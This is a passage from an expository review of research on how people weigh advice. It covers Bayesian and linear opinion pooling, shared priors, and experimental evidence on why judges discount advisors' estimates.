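The derivation assumes that judge and advisor make independent errors. Their errors are partly shared if they have read the same newspapers or started from the same published figure. Suppose a judge and an advisor each forecast the change in a company's sales. Both start from a published forecast of 0 per cent, and each then runs a private survey that is as precise as that forecast. The judge's survey shows 8 per cent, so the judge averages 0 and 8 and estimates 4 per cent. The advisor's survey shows 12 per cent, so the advisor estimates 6 per cent.

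Someone with all the information would average the three sources and get (0 + 8 + 12) / 3 = 6.67, which is higher than either analyst's estimate. Averaging the analysts' estimates of 4 and 6 gives 5. This is too low because it counts the published forecast twice, giving it half of the total weight instead of a third.

The judge can get to 6.67 without seeing the advisor's survey, by adding the two estimates in proportion to their precision and taking the published forecast out once. Each analyst's estimate rests on two equally precise sources, so it counts twice:

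joint estimate = (2 × 4 + 2 × 6 − 1 × 0) / 3 = 6.67

The weights are therefore 2/3 on each analyst and −1/3 on the published forecast. DeGroot and Mortera studied people in this position, with a shared starting belief and different data, in *Optimal Linear Opinion Pools* (1991). The table shows the weight of advice for a judge at 4 who does this correctly.

| Advisor's estimate | Joint estimate | Weight of advice |
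|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 2.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.67 | −0.67 |
| 6 | 6.67 | 1.33 |
| 12 | 10.67 | 0.83 |

When the advisor's estimate is 2, the judge stays at 4 and appears to have ignored it. When it is 3, the judge raises the estimate above 4, because the advisor's survey must have shown 6, which is more evidence that sales will rise. If both analysts say 4, the judge should go to 5.33, and the weight is undefined. In all three cases, the judge is rational and has the same opinion of the advisor.

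The damage is smaller over many forecasts. A line fitted to the judge's shifts would still have a slope of 0.5, because the extra movement away from 0 goes towards the advice as often as away from it. Taking the midpoint is also a reasonable strategy. If each source has an error variance of 1, the error variance is 0.5 for an analyst alone, 0.375 for the midpoint and 0.333 for the joint estimate, so taking the midpoint gives three quarters of the possible improvement.

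Forecasters often have different information. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* gives the example of two analysts, one in Russia and one in the United States, who both follow their local news. But it is risky for a judge to go higher or lower than both estimates without knowing whether the advisor has new evidence or is making the same mistake. On the Norwegian game show, the contestant and advisor were both too high about half the time. A contestant who treated the advisor's high answer as new evidence and went even higher would often have been further from the truth.

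### Is averaging a way of learning from others?

Philosophers have debated a similar question about probabilities. Lehrer and Wagner argued in 1981 for replacing one's own probability with a weighted average of it and other people's, with weights that express respect for each person. Romeijn (2020) points out in *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling* that in most of this literature the weight is given from outside the model, as a measure of something like trust. A Bayesian would instead treat another person's opinion as evidence and ask how likely that person would be to hold it if the claim were true.

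Weighted averaging can agree with Bayesian updating. Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, showed that Bayes' rule gives a weighted average when the judge has specified only what the experts will say on average and requires the rule for combining opinions to meet a consistency condition. Romeijn uses a simple case of their result, with two people and one claim. For any weight between 0 and 1, there is a set of beliefs about the other person that makes averaging with that weight a correct Bayesian update. One condition is that the judge expects the other person's probability to equal their own on average. Otherwise the judge should have revised their own probability before hearing the other person's.

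Romeijn interprets the weight as truth-conduciveness, which is the probability that the other person votes for a claim if it is true, minus the probability that they vote for it if it is false. The simplest case is a yes-or-no answer. If the judge thinks the claim is 40 per cent likely and gives the other person a weight of 0.3, a yes raises the judge's probability to 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58. For Bayes' rule to give the same answer, the judge must think that the other person says yes 58 per cent of the time when the claim is true and 28 per cent of the time when it is false, a difference equal to the weight of 0.3. A researcher could therefore elicit the weight by asking people how often they expect someone to be right, instead of how much they trust them. The equivalence depends on Romeijn's modelling assumptions and does not carry over directly to estimates of quantities, for which the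 precision ratio plays a similar part.

Averaging causes problems when several people share a starting belief. Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995), in *Coherent Combination of Experts' Opinions*, define an expert as someone who began with the same beliefs as you and has since learned more. If you hear from one such expert, you should adopt their probability. If you hear from two, you can sometimes use a weighted average, but the weights can't all be positive. The sales forecast has the same structure, with a weight of −1/3 on the shared starting point. Their analysis also covers ordinary judges, because a judge with private information counts as one more expert.

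In 2018 the philosopher Richard Bradley went further, arguing, in Romeijn's summary, that if people share a starting belief and defer to experts who know more, averaging is consistent with Bayes' rule only when the experts always agree. Dawid and Mortera (2020), in *Resolving some contradictions in the theory of linear opinion pools*, found a mathematical error that in their view invalidates Bradley's main result.

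A simpler argument still supports much of the conclusion, though, as long as both experts get positive weights and no weight is negative. Hearing both experts is more informative than hearing one, so over many questions your final probabilities should vary at least as much as either expert's. But an average varies less than its most variable component, unless the components are identical. Averaging two experts who sometimes disagree therefore gives you probabilities that aren't extreme enough. The remedy is to put a negative weight on your starting belief, which is no longer averaging in Lehrer and Wagner's sense.

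Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, make the related objection that an average can never be more extreme than the most extreme opinion in it. If two doctors start undecided, run different tests and each become 80 per cent sure of a diagnosis, together they should be about 94 per cent sure, but an average leaves them at 80. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, examine a rival rule called upco, which multiplies the odds. Each doctor's odds are 4 to 1, so the combined odds are 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent. They report that, for opinions about objective chances, the rule in effect adds the other person's evidence to your own.

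Upco has its own problem with shared starting beliefs. Suppose both doctors began at 20 per cent because the disease is rare, and each doctor's test raised that to 50. Together they should be 80 per cent sure, but Upco gives 50 because it counts the rarity of the disease twice.

*A pragmatic argument against equal weighting* disputes the idea that the weight expresses competence. If you think a rational and sympathetic friend is at least as competent as you, you should be willing, for a small payment, to let the friend decide whether you take a favourable bet. Averaging violates this condition. Suppose you think an even-money bet has a 60 per cent chance of winning and your friend thinks it has a 45 per cent chance. Your friend would decline it for you, but the average is 52.5 per cent, so by your averaged opinion you should take it, and you would consider your supposedly equal friend's choice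 wrong.

Steele (2012), in *Testimony as evidence*, defended averaging against earlier criticism by Bradley, but the defence requires a very nuanced reading of the weights. That requirement seems right. A weight can summarise one person's response to one opinion, but it depends on what the two people already have in common, so the judge can't reuse it across questions as a measure of the advisor's competence.

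### One weight, several explanations

Even when judge and advisor have separate information, we can't tell from a single weight whose precision the judge has misjudged. Suppose both really have a typical error of 10 coins, and the judge gives the advice a weight of 0.3. The judge would give that weight under any pair of beliefs in which the advisor's precision is about 0.43 times the judge's own.

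| What the judge gets wrong | Judge's error, as the judge sees it | Advisor's error, as the judge sees it | Error the judge expects after the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrates themselves | 6.5 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Underrates the advisor | 10 | 15.3 | 8.4 |
| Some of each | 8.1 | 12.4 | 6.8 |

The revised estimates are the same in all three rows, and their actual typical error is 7.6 coins, but the first judge is overconfident in the result and the second is underconfident. Researchers can therefore distinguish between the explanations by asking people how far off they think they are, before and after advice, or by asking them directly about the advisor's accuracy.

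The weight also depends on how strongly the judge assumes their errors are correlated with the advisor's. A judge who thinks the advisor tends to make the same mistakes has less reason to move towards advice that is slightly worse than their own estimate. The table shows the perceived precision ratio that would justify each of two common weights.

| Correlation the judge assumes | Ratio implied by a weight of 0.30 | Ratio implied by a weight of 0.39 |
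|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

If judges assume a correlation of 0.8 between their own errors and the advisor's, a weight of 0.39 implies that they think the advisor is only 8 per cent less precise than they are. Correlation can't produce discounting on its own, since equally precise people should still get equal weight, but it can turn a small perceived advantage in precision into a low weight on advice. People in judge–advisor experiments usually receive no information about the correlation, and researchers can't infer what they assume from the weight of advice.

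Effort can also lower the weight. Bosch-Rosa, Bulutay and Kassner (2026), in *Overprecision and (Ir)rational Inattention*, add it to the Bayesian formula:

weight = V / (V + variance of the information's error + variance due to inattention)

Here V is the variance people attribute to their own estimate. Someone who is overprecise, meaning they think their estimate is more accurate than it is, has a V that is too small. Someone who skims the information has a large third term. Either one leads to a low weight on the advice.

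In the full model, people choose how much attention to give, and inattention and overprecision reinforce each other. In Bosch-Rosa and colleagues' illustration, a well-calibrated person gives advice a weight of 0.44 when attention takes little effort and 0.38 when it takes twice as much. For a person who thinks their own estimate is twice as precise as it really is, the weight falls from 0.21 to 0.08. Paying people more for accuracy should make them more attentive, but it wouldn't correct their overprecision.

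### Changing how sure people are

If the weight reflects perceived precision, making people less sure of their own estimate should raise the weight they give to new information. Two experiments have tested this, although neither used advice from another person.

Bosch-Rosa and colleagues showed 1,200 people in Germany photographs of groups, such as the physicists at the 1927 Solvay conference. Participants estimated the average age of the people in each picture and how far off their answer was likely to be. After five pictures, two thirds of them learned whether they had usually been further from the truth than they expected, or closer. Participants then judged five new pictures, for which they saw fifteen of the real ages scattered across the screen and could revise their estimate. For half of the participants, 85 irrelevant words such as "table" surrounded the ages, which made them harder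 to pick out.

People with no feedback and no distracting words gave the ages a weight of 0.595, while those who had learned that they were overprecise gave them a weight of 0.66. If the feedback changed only their opinion of their own estimates, it made them think those estimates were about a quarter less precise. Because the information itself was the same, this is direct evidence for reading the weight as perceived precision, but it is not strong evidence. The researchers used a one-sided test, and a conventional two-sided test would put the result just short of significance (p of about 0.08), although the estimate was somewhat firmer when they controlled for age, education and similar characteristics. Learning that they had been too cautious made no detectable difference to people's weights.

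The distracting words lowered the weight by 0.138, twice as much as the feedback raised it. Under the precision formula, the resulting weight of 0.457 would mean that these participants thought the ages 43 per cent less precise than the other group did. But both groups saw the same fifteen ages, and the distracted participants probably just found them harder to read and average. Cluttered or poorly presented advice could likewise lower the weight without reducing trust in the advisor.

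The planned analysis found no sign that overprecision and effort reinforce each other, which the model predicts. A later, more detailed analysis found that the words had a larger effect on overprecise people. The researchers suspect that the feedback also changed how difficult people thought the task was, which may have hidden the effect in the planned analysis. Because they devised the second analysis after the first found no such effect, its result needs testing on new data.

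Chan, Charness and colleagues (2024), in *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, found that confidence can reduce people's response to new information even when it shouldn't. Their 118 participants saw a grid of 100 black and white squares, each standing for a project that had failed or succeeded. The computer picked one square at random, and participants stated the probability that it was white. They then saw the result of a test of that square, which was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time, and answered again. The grid appeared for a quarter of a second in the first half of the experiment and for up to 30 seconds, long enough to count the squares, in the second half.

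People who have only glimpsed the grid are less sure how many squares are white. That should not affect how far they move, because the question is about a single square. Suppose one person knows that 40 of the 100 squares are white, and another thinks the number is equally likely to be 20 or 60. Both should put the chance that the square is white at 40 per cent. If a test that is right 80 per cent of the time then indicates white, both should raise their estimate to 73 per cent.

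Chan and colleagues estimated how much weight people gave to the test and to their own first answer. The weights apply to the logarithm of the odds, and both would equal 1 under Bayes' rule.

| Time to see the grid | Weight on the test | Weight on the first answer | Shortfall from Bayes' rule, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 seconds | 0.35 | 0.76 | 8.1 |
| Up to 30 seconds | 0.24 | 0.88 | 11.9 |

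With these weights, the person who should go from 40 to 73 per cent would reach 54 after a glimpse of the grid and only 49 after a long look. About 35 per cent of participants did not change their answers in the second half. Participants' responses to the test were further from the right one when they knew the grid better.

At the end, 82 per cent of participants agreed that they should respond less to the test the more confident they were in their first belief. This is a good rule for someone who estimates how many squares are white and then hears another person's count. Perhaps people learn it in such situations and apply it where it doesn't belong. Participants also ignored the uncertainty of a first answer near 50 per cent. People who start there should move furthest, but participants moved by about the same number of points wherever they started.

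Everyone in the experiment saw the quick grids first, so tiredness or boredom may have contributed to the smaller changes in the second half. If confidence caused the smaller changes, a judge's weight does reflect how sure the judge feels, but the formula turns that feeling into a precision ratio only for people who know when their confidence is relevant.

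## Why people discount advice

Suppose a judge estimates that a jar holds 150 coins, hears 163 from an equally accurate advisor and answers 154. The judge has moved 31% of the way towards the advice, a weight of advice of 0.31, although the midpoint would have been a better answer on average. Psychologists have proposed five explanations. The judge may know the reasons for their own figure but not for the advisor's, think they are better at the task, adjust too little from their starting point, dislike giving up their own answer or suspect the advisor's motives.

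### What each explanation changes

| Explanation | What it changes | What should reduce discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Access to reasons | Perceived precision of the advice, whose basis the judge can't see | Showing the judge what the advice rests on |
| Belief in one's own superiority | Perceived precision of the judge's own estimate relative to the advice | Correcting the judge's opinion of both |
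| Anchoring | How far the judge adjusts from the first figure | Having no first figure |
| Attachment to one's own opinion | The cost of changing the answer | Making the answer someone else's |
| Caution about motives | The perceived chance that the advice is honest | A reason to trust the advisor's intentions |

Anchoring and attachment can lead people to discount advice even when they have no mistaken belief about precision. An anchored judge may think the advisor is equally good and still stop at 154, because they start at 150 and move up in small steps until the answer seems reasonable.

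Attachment works like a price on moving. If the judge dislikes moving, and dislikes large moves more, this cost comes on top of the extra squared error from a wrong weight:

total cost = (weight − best weight)² × distance² + k × weight² × distance²

Here k is the strength of the dislike. The total penalty is lowest when the weight equals the best weight divided by 1 + k, so a judge with a best weight of 0.5 and a k of two thirds will use 0.3. If changing the answer instead carries the same penalty however large the change, the judge should ignore near advice, which offers little gain, and move to the midpoint when the advice is far away. People do ignore near advice most often. But in experiments by Schultze and colleagues, people estimating historical dates still ignored about 40 per cent of distant advice, so a fixed penalty can't be the whole explanation.

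Caution can be put into a formula too. If a dishonest figure carries no information about the coins, then

weight of advice = chance that the advice is honest × weight that honest advice deserves

If people discounted advice only because they doubted the advisor's honesty, a weight of 0.3 on an equally accurate advisor would mean they saw a 60 per cent chance that the advisor was honest. The pooled mean weight of 0.39 would mean 78 per cent. Both figures are low for advisors who are fellow students with nothing to gain by lying.

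### One's own estimate and other people's

People evidently know how to average estimates, but something stops them from doing so when one of the estimates is their own. Discounting therefore doesn't seem to come from a failure to understand that averaging cancels errors. Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, compared people who revised their own estimate after seeing someone else's with people who combined the estimates of others. Both groups received the same feedback about the accuracy of past judgements. Participants often ignored the advice when revising, but averaged when combining.

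Soll and Mannes also tested whether people overweight their own judgement because they have access to their own reasons or because they believe they are better than others, and concluded that neither explanation was enough. In Trouche and colleagues' description of the tests, taking away the cues on which judges had based their estimates did not reduce discounting, as it should have if access to reasons were the cause. Judges did rate their own ability too highly compared with the advisors', but they still discounted advice after the researchers controlled for this. That control depends on accurate ratings, because if people report their opinion of themselves imprecisely, some of its effect will remain in the data and look like the effect of another cause.

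Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel stopped some judges from forming their own opinion. In their first study, 34 students estimated the calories in a food before seeing advice. A comparison group of 33 saw six estimates for a food identified only by a letter, such as "K", so they had only other people's numbers to go on. In the second and third studies, the students who knew the food saw other people's estimates without first giving their own. The table shows average errors in calories and average confidence that the final estimate was within 15 per cent of the truth.

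| Study | Error, food named | Error, food hidden | Error of plain average | Confidence, food named | Confidence, food hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 76 | 66 | 55 | 56% | 47% |
| Second | 76 | 66 | 54 | 56% | 48% |
| Third | 78 | 64 | 57 | 58% | 44% |

Students who did not know what they were judging were more accurate and less confident than students who did, and their answers were closer to the plain average of the estimates. In the first study, they chose the first figure in the list 12 per cent of the time, whereas students who knew the food kept their own estimate more than half of the time. The students who did not know the food were still less accurate than the plain average, so part of the loss in accuracy comes from combining numbers by eye.

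The second study shows that people can favour their own view without writing down an estimate. Knowing which food the estimates were for was enough, presumably because students thought of a figure and then gave more weight to the estimates near it.

In the third study, students who initially did not know the food's name gave an estimate, then learned the name and could revise their answer. They did so about 80 per cent of the time. Their final estimates were off by 66 calories on average, about the same as before and still well below the 78 calories for students who had known the name from the start. Both groups ended up with the same information but received it in a different order.

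The effect of order fits anchoring better than it fits access to reasons, which Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel think best explains their results. By the end, both groups could think of equally many reasons for their own view of the food, but one group had started from a figure close to the average of the advice. The researchers object that nobody in the second or third study had an explicit anchor. That is true of the students who knew the food, but those who learned its name late had just typed an estimate.

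There is also evidence against equating discounting with anchoring. Trouche and colleagues point out that anchors usually have only short-term effects, while judges still discount advice after several other tasks in between. When Rebholz, Röseler and Groß compared the two effects, individual differences were highly reliable for advice taking but not for anchoring.

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel reject belief in one's own superiority as an explanation for discounting because it can't by itself explain why judges give better advice more weight. This objection fails if the belief is a matter of degree. A judge who believes they are three times as precise as they really are gives an equally accurate advisor a weight of 0.25, and gives an advisor four times as precise as the judge really is a weight of 0.57. Both weights are too low, but the better advisor still gets more than twice as much weight.

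They also doubt that commitment to an earlier answer can explain much, because their students worked alone on neutral questions and earned money for accuracy. The students were therefore unlikely to be protecting a reputation, but people can be attached to an answer that nobody else knows about.

### Own answers disguised as advice

If people favour their own estimates because they know the reasons for them, they should favour them even when they think the estimates are someone else's. Trouche and colleagues tested this with a method called choice blindness, in which experimenters secretly change a record of what participants said earlier. American participants recruited online estimated life expectancy in eight countries, then saw each of their answers again next to another participant's. On one or two questions, the experimenters labelled the participant's own answer as the other person's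 and a different figure as the participant's own.

In the first experiment, the researchers invented the false answer. A judge who had said 72 years read that they had said 67 and that another person had said 72. In the second, the false answer was the judge's real answer to another question. A judge who had said 80 years for one country and 65 for another read, for the first country, that they had said 65 and someone else 80. The third repeated this with both figures lowered by one year, so that neither would look familiar, and the fourth asked people to answer as fast as possible. The table shows the mean weights on the figure presented as advice, for people who did not report noticing the change.

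| Experiment | People | Ordinary questions | Questions with false labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, invented answer | 76 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Second, answers swapped | 84 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Third, swapped and lowered by a year | 33 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Fourth, the same at speed | 37 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

On the ordinary questions in the first experiment, people gave their own answer a weight of 0.77 and the advice 0.23. When their own answer was disguised as advice, they gave it 0.39. It should have received about 0.77 if only the reasons behind an answer mattered, and 0.23 if only the label mattered. The result is 30 per cent of the way from 0.23 to 0.77. In the other three experiments, the result was between 9 and 18 per cent of the way from the weight expected if only the label mattered to the weight expected if only the reasons did, so the label mattered more in all four.

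Trouche and colleagues suspect that the remaining effect comes from repetition rather than reasons, because people tend to believe statements more when they have seen them before. In the first experiment, judges had already produced the disguised answer but had never seen the invented one. Judges did give the disguised answer less weight in the second experiment, where both figures were familiar.

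The people in the table are not a random sample, though. The analysis excluded the 16 to 32 per cent of participants who said they had noticed something. People who remember how they reached an answer are probably more likely to notice that it has changed, so the analysis may have kept mainly those who had few reasons to draw on. However, most of those who said they had noticed could not name the question, which suggests that many were guessing.

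People might also invent reasons for any figure they believe is theirs. This biased version of the access-to-reasons explanation fits the results with false labels well. The fourth experiment tested it by giving people less time to think. They answered in 5.4 seconds on average instead of 6.3, and discounted the advice just as much. But 0.9 seconds is a small difference, and finding a reason such as "that sounds about right for Russia" hardly takes longer than that.

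A similar experiment by Harvey and Harries (2004), which Trouche and colleagues summarise, varied a forecast's origin and its label separately. Judges combined forecasts from four advisors, one of which could be their own earlier forecast, labelled truthfully or not. They gave a forecast extra weight if it was their own, and just as much extra weight if it was only labelled as their own. Either the label or the judge's own earlier thinking is therefore enough to increase the weight a forecast gets.

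The results with false labels are evidence against access to real reasons as the main explanation. They don't rule out the other explanations, since a judge who feels superior, is attached to an answer or distrusts strangers will also prefer the figure marked as their own. Trouche and colleagues looked for signs of superiority by checking whether more accurate participants took less advice, and found no relation. That is a weak test, because people who think they are good at something often aren't. Yaniv's better-informed students, however, did take less advice than the others.

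### An advisor with a better view

Experimenters can also show judges why an advisor's estimate might be better than theirs. *Seeing Things Differently* (Kumar, Tham and Steyvers, 2025) used computer images of jars containing cylinders, disks or spheres, seen from five angles between the side and the top. Stacked disks are easy to count from the side, and upright cylinders are easy to count from above. In a preliminary experiment, 200 people chose which of two views would produce the better estimate, and they mostly chose the view from which another 100 people had made smaller errors. People could therefore tell when someone else had a better view.

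In the main experiment, 275 people estimated the number of objects in a jar, then saw an earlier participant's estimate and a picture of that person's viewpoint. The picture showed an empty jar, so it gave no new information about the number. People gave the advice more weight when the advisor's view was better than their own. But the average weight was only 0.38 or 0.39, depending on the objects, and Kumar and colleagues calculate that this was too little whether the advisor's view was better, worse or about as good.

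Their benchmark is too low for advisors with a better view than the judge and too high for advisors with a worse one. For each trial, they used the true number of objects to calculate the weight on advice that would have given the right answer, which nobody could know in advance. They moved weights outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest limit, then compared the average with the weight people actually gave. If errors are independent and normally distributed and the advisor's typical error is half the judge's, this average is about 0.66, although the best fixed weight is 0.8. If the judge's typical error is half the advisor's, the average is about 0.34 and the best fixed weight is 0.2. The evidence that people discounted advisors with a better view is therefore stronger than it looks, but they may have discounted advisors with a worse view less than the figures suggest, or not at all.

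Kumar and colleagues think that showing the advisor's viewpoint lessens discounting. But all their participants saw the viewpoint, so the experiment has no comparison group, and the average weight participants gave the advice, 0.38, is almost exactly the average in the literature. The experiment shows that people use information about what advice is based on, but not that this information brings the average weight closer to the right one.

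Of the 275 participants, 75 read that the same kind of advice came from an AI system, and they gave it a weight between 0.46 and 0.49. They may have thought that software counts better, or that it has no reason to mislead them.

### Seven artificial advisers

In most of these experiments, judges could reasonably discount advice because they might not know how good the adviser was or how sure it was about a particular answer. Zonca and colleagues removed both reasons in their experiments with moving dots by showing participants the adviser's confidence along with its answer, and the true direction after every trial. The first experiment had 46 participants and the second had 43. Each participant completed 54 trials with each of the seven advisers and earned money for accurate final answers.

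The computer built each adviser from the participant's own record. One adviser matched the participant in accuracy, average confidence and how well confidence tracked accuracy. Two others differed in accuracy, one more accurate than the participant and one less. Another two were as accurate as the participant but 20 percentage points more or less confident. Of the remaining two, one had confidence that was a good guide to whether its answer was right, and the other had confidence that was no guide at all.

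The benchmark was a Bayesian model that initially treated every level of ability as equally likely for both participant and adviser. In the first experiment, it updated its estimates of both abilities from the feedback after every trial. The table shows how many percentage points participants' final accuracy fell below the model's.

| Adviser, compared with the participant | First experiment | Second experiment |
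|---|---|---|
| More accurate | 12 | 10 |
| Confidence a better guide to accuracy | 8 | 6 |
| The same in every respect | 4 | 4 |
| Less confident | 4 | no clear shortfall |
| More confident | 3 (not significant) | no clear shortfall |
| Less accurate | 1 (not significant) | no clear shortfall |
| Confidence no guide to accuracy | 0 | no clear shortfall |

Advice still raised average accuracy in the first experiment from 42 to 51 per cent, and by 16 points with the more accurate adviser. But participants' final answers were then 6 points less accurate than that adviser's, so they would have done better to copy all its answers. The model may be a slightly unfair standard, because the researchers trained it on agents made by the same procedure as the advisers, so it started with information about how such advisers err. This advantage affects the shortfalls in the table, but not the comparison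 of weights.

In the first experiment, participants gave advice a mean weight of 0.36. The weight should have averaged about 0.5, because the advisers were right 45 per cent of the time on average and the participants 46 per cent. After each block of trials, participants estimated both percentages. They overestimated both, putting their own accuracy at 55 per cent and the advisers' at 56. They therefore discounted the advice even though they considered the advisers about as accurate as themselves.

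The earlier example of a judge who can tell easy jars from hard ones does not explain the discounting in this experiment. That judge gives advice less than half the weight because the adviser's uncertainty is hidden, but here every piece of advice came with a confidence rating, and the matched adviser's ratings were exactly as informative as the participant's own.

Zonca and colleagues also measured how strongly the weight depended on what participants knew. The next table, calculated from their fitted coefficients, shows the weight on an adviser who matches the participant and how much it changes when the adviser differs by 20 percentage points.

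| Situation | Participants | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Adviser more accurate | +0.06 | +0.17 |
| Adviser more confident on average | +0.06 | +0.03 |
| Adviser more confident on this trial, allowing for its average | +0.10 | +0.14 |

When an adviser was more accurate, participants raised the weight they gave the advice by only about a third as much as they should have. They raised it by the same amount for an adviser who was overconfident but no more accurate. From these figures, the weight they gave the more accurate adviser works out at 0.43, when it should have been 0.70.

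People should change their answer less when they are sure of it and more when the adviser is sure. Compared with the model, participants underused their own confidence slightly and the adviser's about seven times as much. They discounted both the adviser's answers and the adviser's confidence in them.

In the second experiment, participants received descriptions of their own and their adviser's accuracy, average confidence and reliability of confidence. This should have removed any discounting caused by not knowing these things, but the mean weight on advice was still only 0.35. Participants used differences in confidence on individual trials a little better than in the first experiment, but overall their weights were no closer to the best ones. They also remained overconfident, rating themselves 63 per cent likely to be right when they were right 47 per cent of the time.

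Zonca and colleagues describe two errors. The first is a general preference for one's own answer, which lowers the weight given to every adviser. The second is a failure to apply general knowledge about an adviser to decisions on particular trials, so the weight changes too little from one adviser to the next. They connect the second with behavioural attenuation, a wider tendency to respond too weakly to all sorts of relevant information. The second error also resembles an old finding by the psychologist Ward Edwards. His participants drew poker chips from a bag to work out which bag it was, and they needed between two and five chips to change their minds as much as one should have. Distrust of other people can't explain their slowness, because they received no advice.

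The third of participants who weighted advice worst gained 2 points of accuracy or less from most advisers, while the third who weighted it best gained 13. More overconfident people discounted advice more and made less use of differences in accuracy, though they also tended to be worse at the task. These correlations suggest that belief in one's own answer accounts for some of the variation between people, even if it doesn't explain the average amount of discounting.

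### What this does to perceived precision

If participants gave advice a weight of 0.36 because of how precise they thought it was, they would have considered the advisers 0.56 times as precise as themselves, with a typical error a third larger. Assuming normally distributed errors, someone who thinks they are within 10 degrees of the truth 55 per cent of the time should then think an adviser is within 10 degrees 43 per cent of the time. Participants put the adviser's figure at 56 per cent, 13 percentage points higher than the weight implies.

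The precision reading could still be right if participants' summaries differed from what they felt during the trials. They might have remembered an adviser as often right but sometimes badly wrong, and a hit rate does not capture the size of the misses. Or they might have felt surer of each answer than they later reported. Their average confidence during the first experiment was 69 per cent, well above their later estimate of 55. But the matched adviser's average confidence copied the participant's, so feeling sure explains a low weight on advice only if people believe their own confidence and not the adviser's.

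The weight a judge gives to advice is therefore a poor measure of how accurate the judge thinks the advisor is. Changes in the weight are a better guide, since participants gave more weight to advisors they rated as more accurate, but these changes are too small. A rise in weight from 0.37 to 0.43 implies a 28 per cent rise in perceived precision, while the model's rise from 0.53 to 0.70 implies about 107 per cent. Converting weights into precision ratios will probably underestimate how different two advisors seem to the judge.

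### Is discounting sensible outside the laboratory?

The remaining defence of discounting is that people apply good habits in an unusual situation. Trouche and colleagues call their version "vigilant conservatism". Other people's interests rarely match our own exactly, so it makes sense to favour our existing beliefs until we have a reason to trust the source or have heard a good argument. This explains the purpose of discounting and is compatible with any mechanism that might produce it.

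Jaquiery's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Exploring Social Metacognition* (2021), uses evolutionary simulations to explore why people discount advice. In these simulations, strategies that serve their users well become more common over the generations. Advice could be deliberately misleading, based on less careful work than the judge's own, or easy to misunderstand because people express confidence in different ways. Discounting evolved in all three cases. According to the chapter *Sensitivity of advice-taking to context*, it could emerge even when agents rarely met harmful advice.

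The simulations show that discounting can be advantageous under these conditions, but not that it evolved in people for this reason. Jaquiery doubts whether humans have been giving each other advice long enough for genes to adapt to misunderstood confidence. Learning and culture could produce the same habit more quickly.

People who have taken part in several psychology experiments have reason to be cautious about advice, because experimenters often invent it, sometimes so that half of it points away from the truth. Trouche and colleagues also lied to participants about which answers were their own.

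In two experiments reported in the chapter *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, Jaquiery tested whether people adjust to an advisor's intentions. Participants read that some advisors would give the best advice they could and that others might sometimes mislead them, but the computer generated all the advice in the same way. They placed an 11-year marker on a timeline to date an event, saw where an advisor had put a marker, rated the advice as honest, possibly deceptive or deceptive, and answered again.

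In one experiment, participants had the same advisor for a block of questions. In the other, they had a new advisor for each question, drawn from a group that was either entirely helpful or included some deceivers. The table covers only advice that participants rated as honest.

| Experiment | People analysed | Advisors described as helpful | Advisors who might mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same advisor | 17 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
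| New advisor each time | 46 | 0.55 | 0.44 |

People gave a possible deceiver's advice less weight even when they believed it. They also rated such advice as deceptive more often, and when they did, they almost ignored it, giving it a mean weight of 0.18 in the smaller experiment and 0.06 in the larger. Both experiments had few participants, but the smaller one repeated an earlier study's design and got the same result.

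This is good evidence that suspicion lowers the weight on advice, but it doesn't show whether suspicion causes ordinary discounting. Neither experiment had a group that heard nothing about the advisors' intentions, so we can't tell whether people treat an ordinary stranger more like the helpful advisor or more like the possible deceiver. The advice was also accurate enough to justify far more than half the weight. In the smaller experiment, participants' first answers were off by 19 years on average and the advice by 8. In the larger one, the errors were 15 and 9 years. If the errors are independent, these figures justify weights of about 0.85 and 0.73. In both experiments, people gave the advice 0.18 less weight than that, even when they considered it honest and had reason to trust the advisors. However, they had no feedback on these advisors and may not have known how much better the advice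 was.

Watson and Morgan, in *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information*, gave people real incentives instead of descriptions of them. Two players answered the same questions in turn. When the incentives were competitive, dishonest advice did better and information from the other player had less influence. People were right to be more careful then, but this doesn't explain why they discount advice when nobody is competing.

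Jaquiery found no support for the idea that people discount advice because they can't interpret an unfamiliar advisor's confidence. Advice had the same influence whether it came from one advisor throughout or from a different one each time. In another experiment, people responded to how confident an advisor sounded but ignored whether that advisor usually sounded confident. Jaquiery considers both results inconclusive, since participants may have paid little attention to who was advising them.

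If people discount advice because it might be bad, they should discount it less as that risk disappears. Participants in the study by Zonca and colleagues knew that their advisers were software with stable abilities, saw the right answer after every trial and received 378 pieces of advice in all, yet they gave the advice a mean weight of 0.36 or 0.35. Jaquiery suggests that people have expectations about advice in general, called hyper-priors, that a single experiment is too short to change. That may be true, but it also means that no laboratory result showing persistent discounting could count against the theory. A better test would follow people for months with an adviser whose record they can check, and see whether the weight they give its advice approaches the right one.

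The number of advisors is a harder problem for this defence, as Jaquiery admits. Yaniv and Milyavsky's students gave eight opinions about as much influence as two. But a suspicious judge should give a crowd much more weight than a single advisor, because one stranger might be lying or careless, while eight strangers who have never met are unlikely to mislead in the same direction.

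## How trust parameters translate into a weight on advice

Economists, statisticians and computer scientists model groups whose members learn from one another. Most of these models include a number, often called trust, that sets how strongly one member's estimate moves another's, but its meaning varies between models. A trust of 0.4 can mean that the judge moves 40 per cent of the way towards the advice, that the judge treats the advice as 0.4 times as precise as it is, or that the judge sees a 40 per cent chance that the advisor is useful. If judge and advisor are equally accurate, these three judges give the advice average weights of 0.40, 0.29 and 0.20 respectively.

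### Trust as the weight itself

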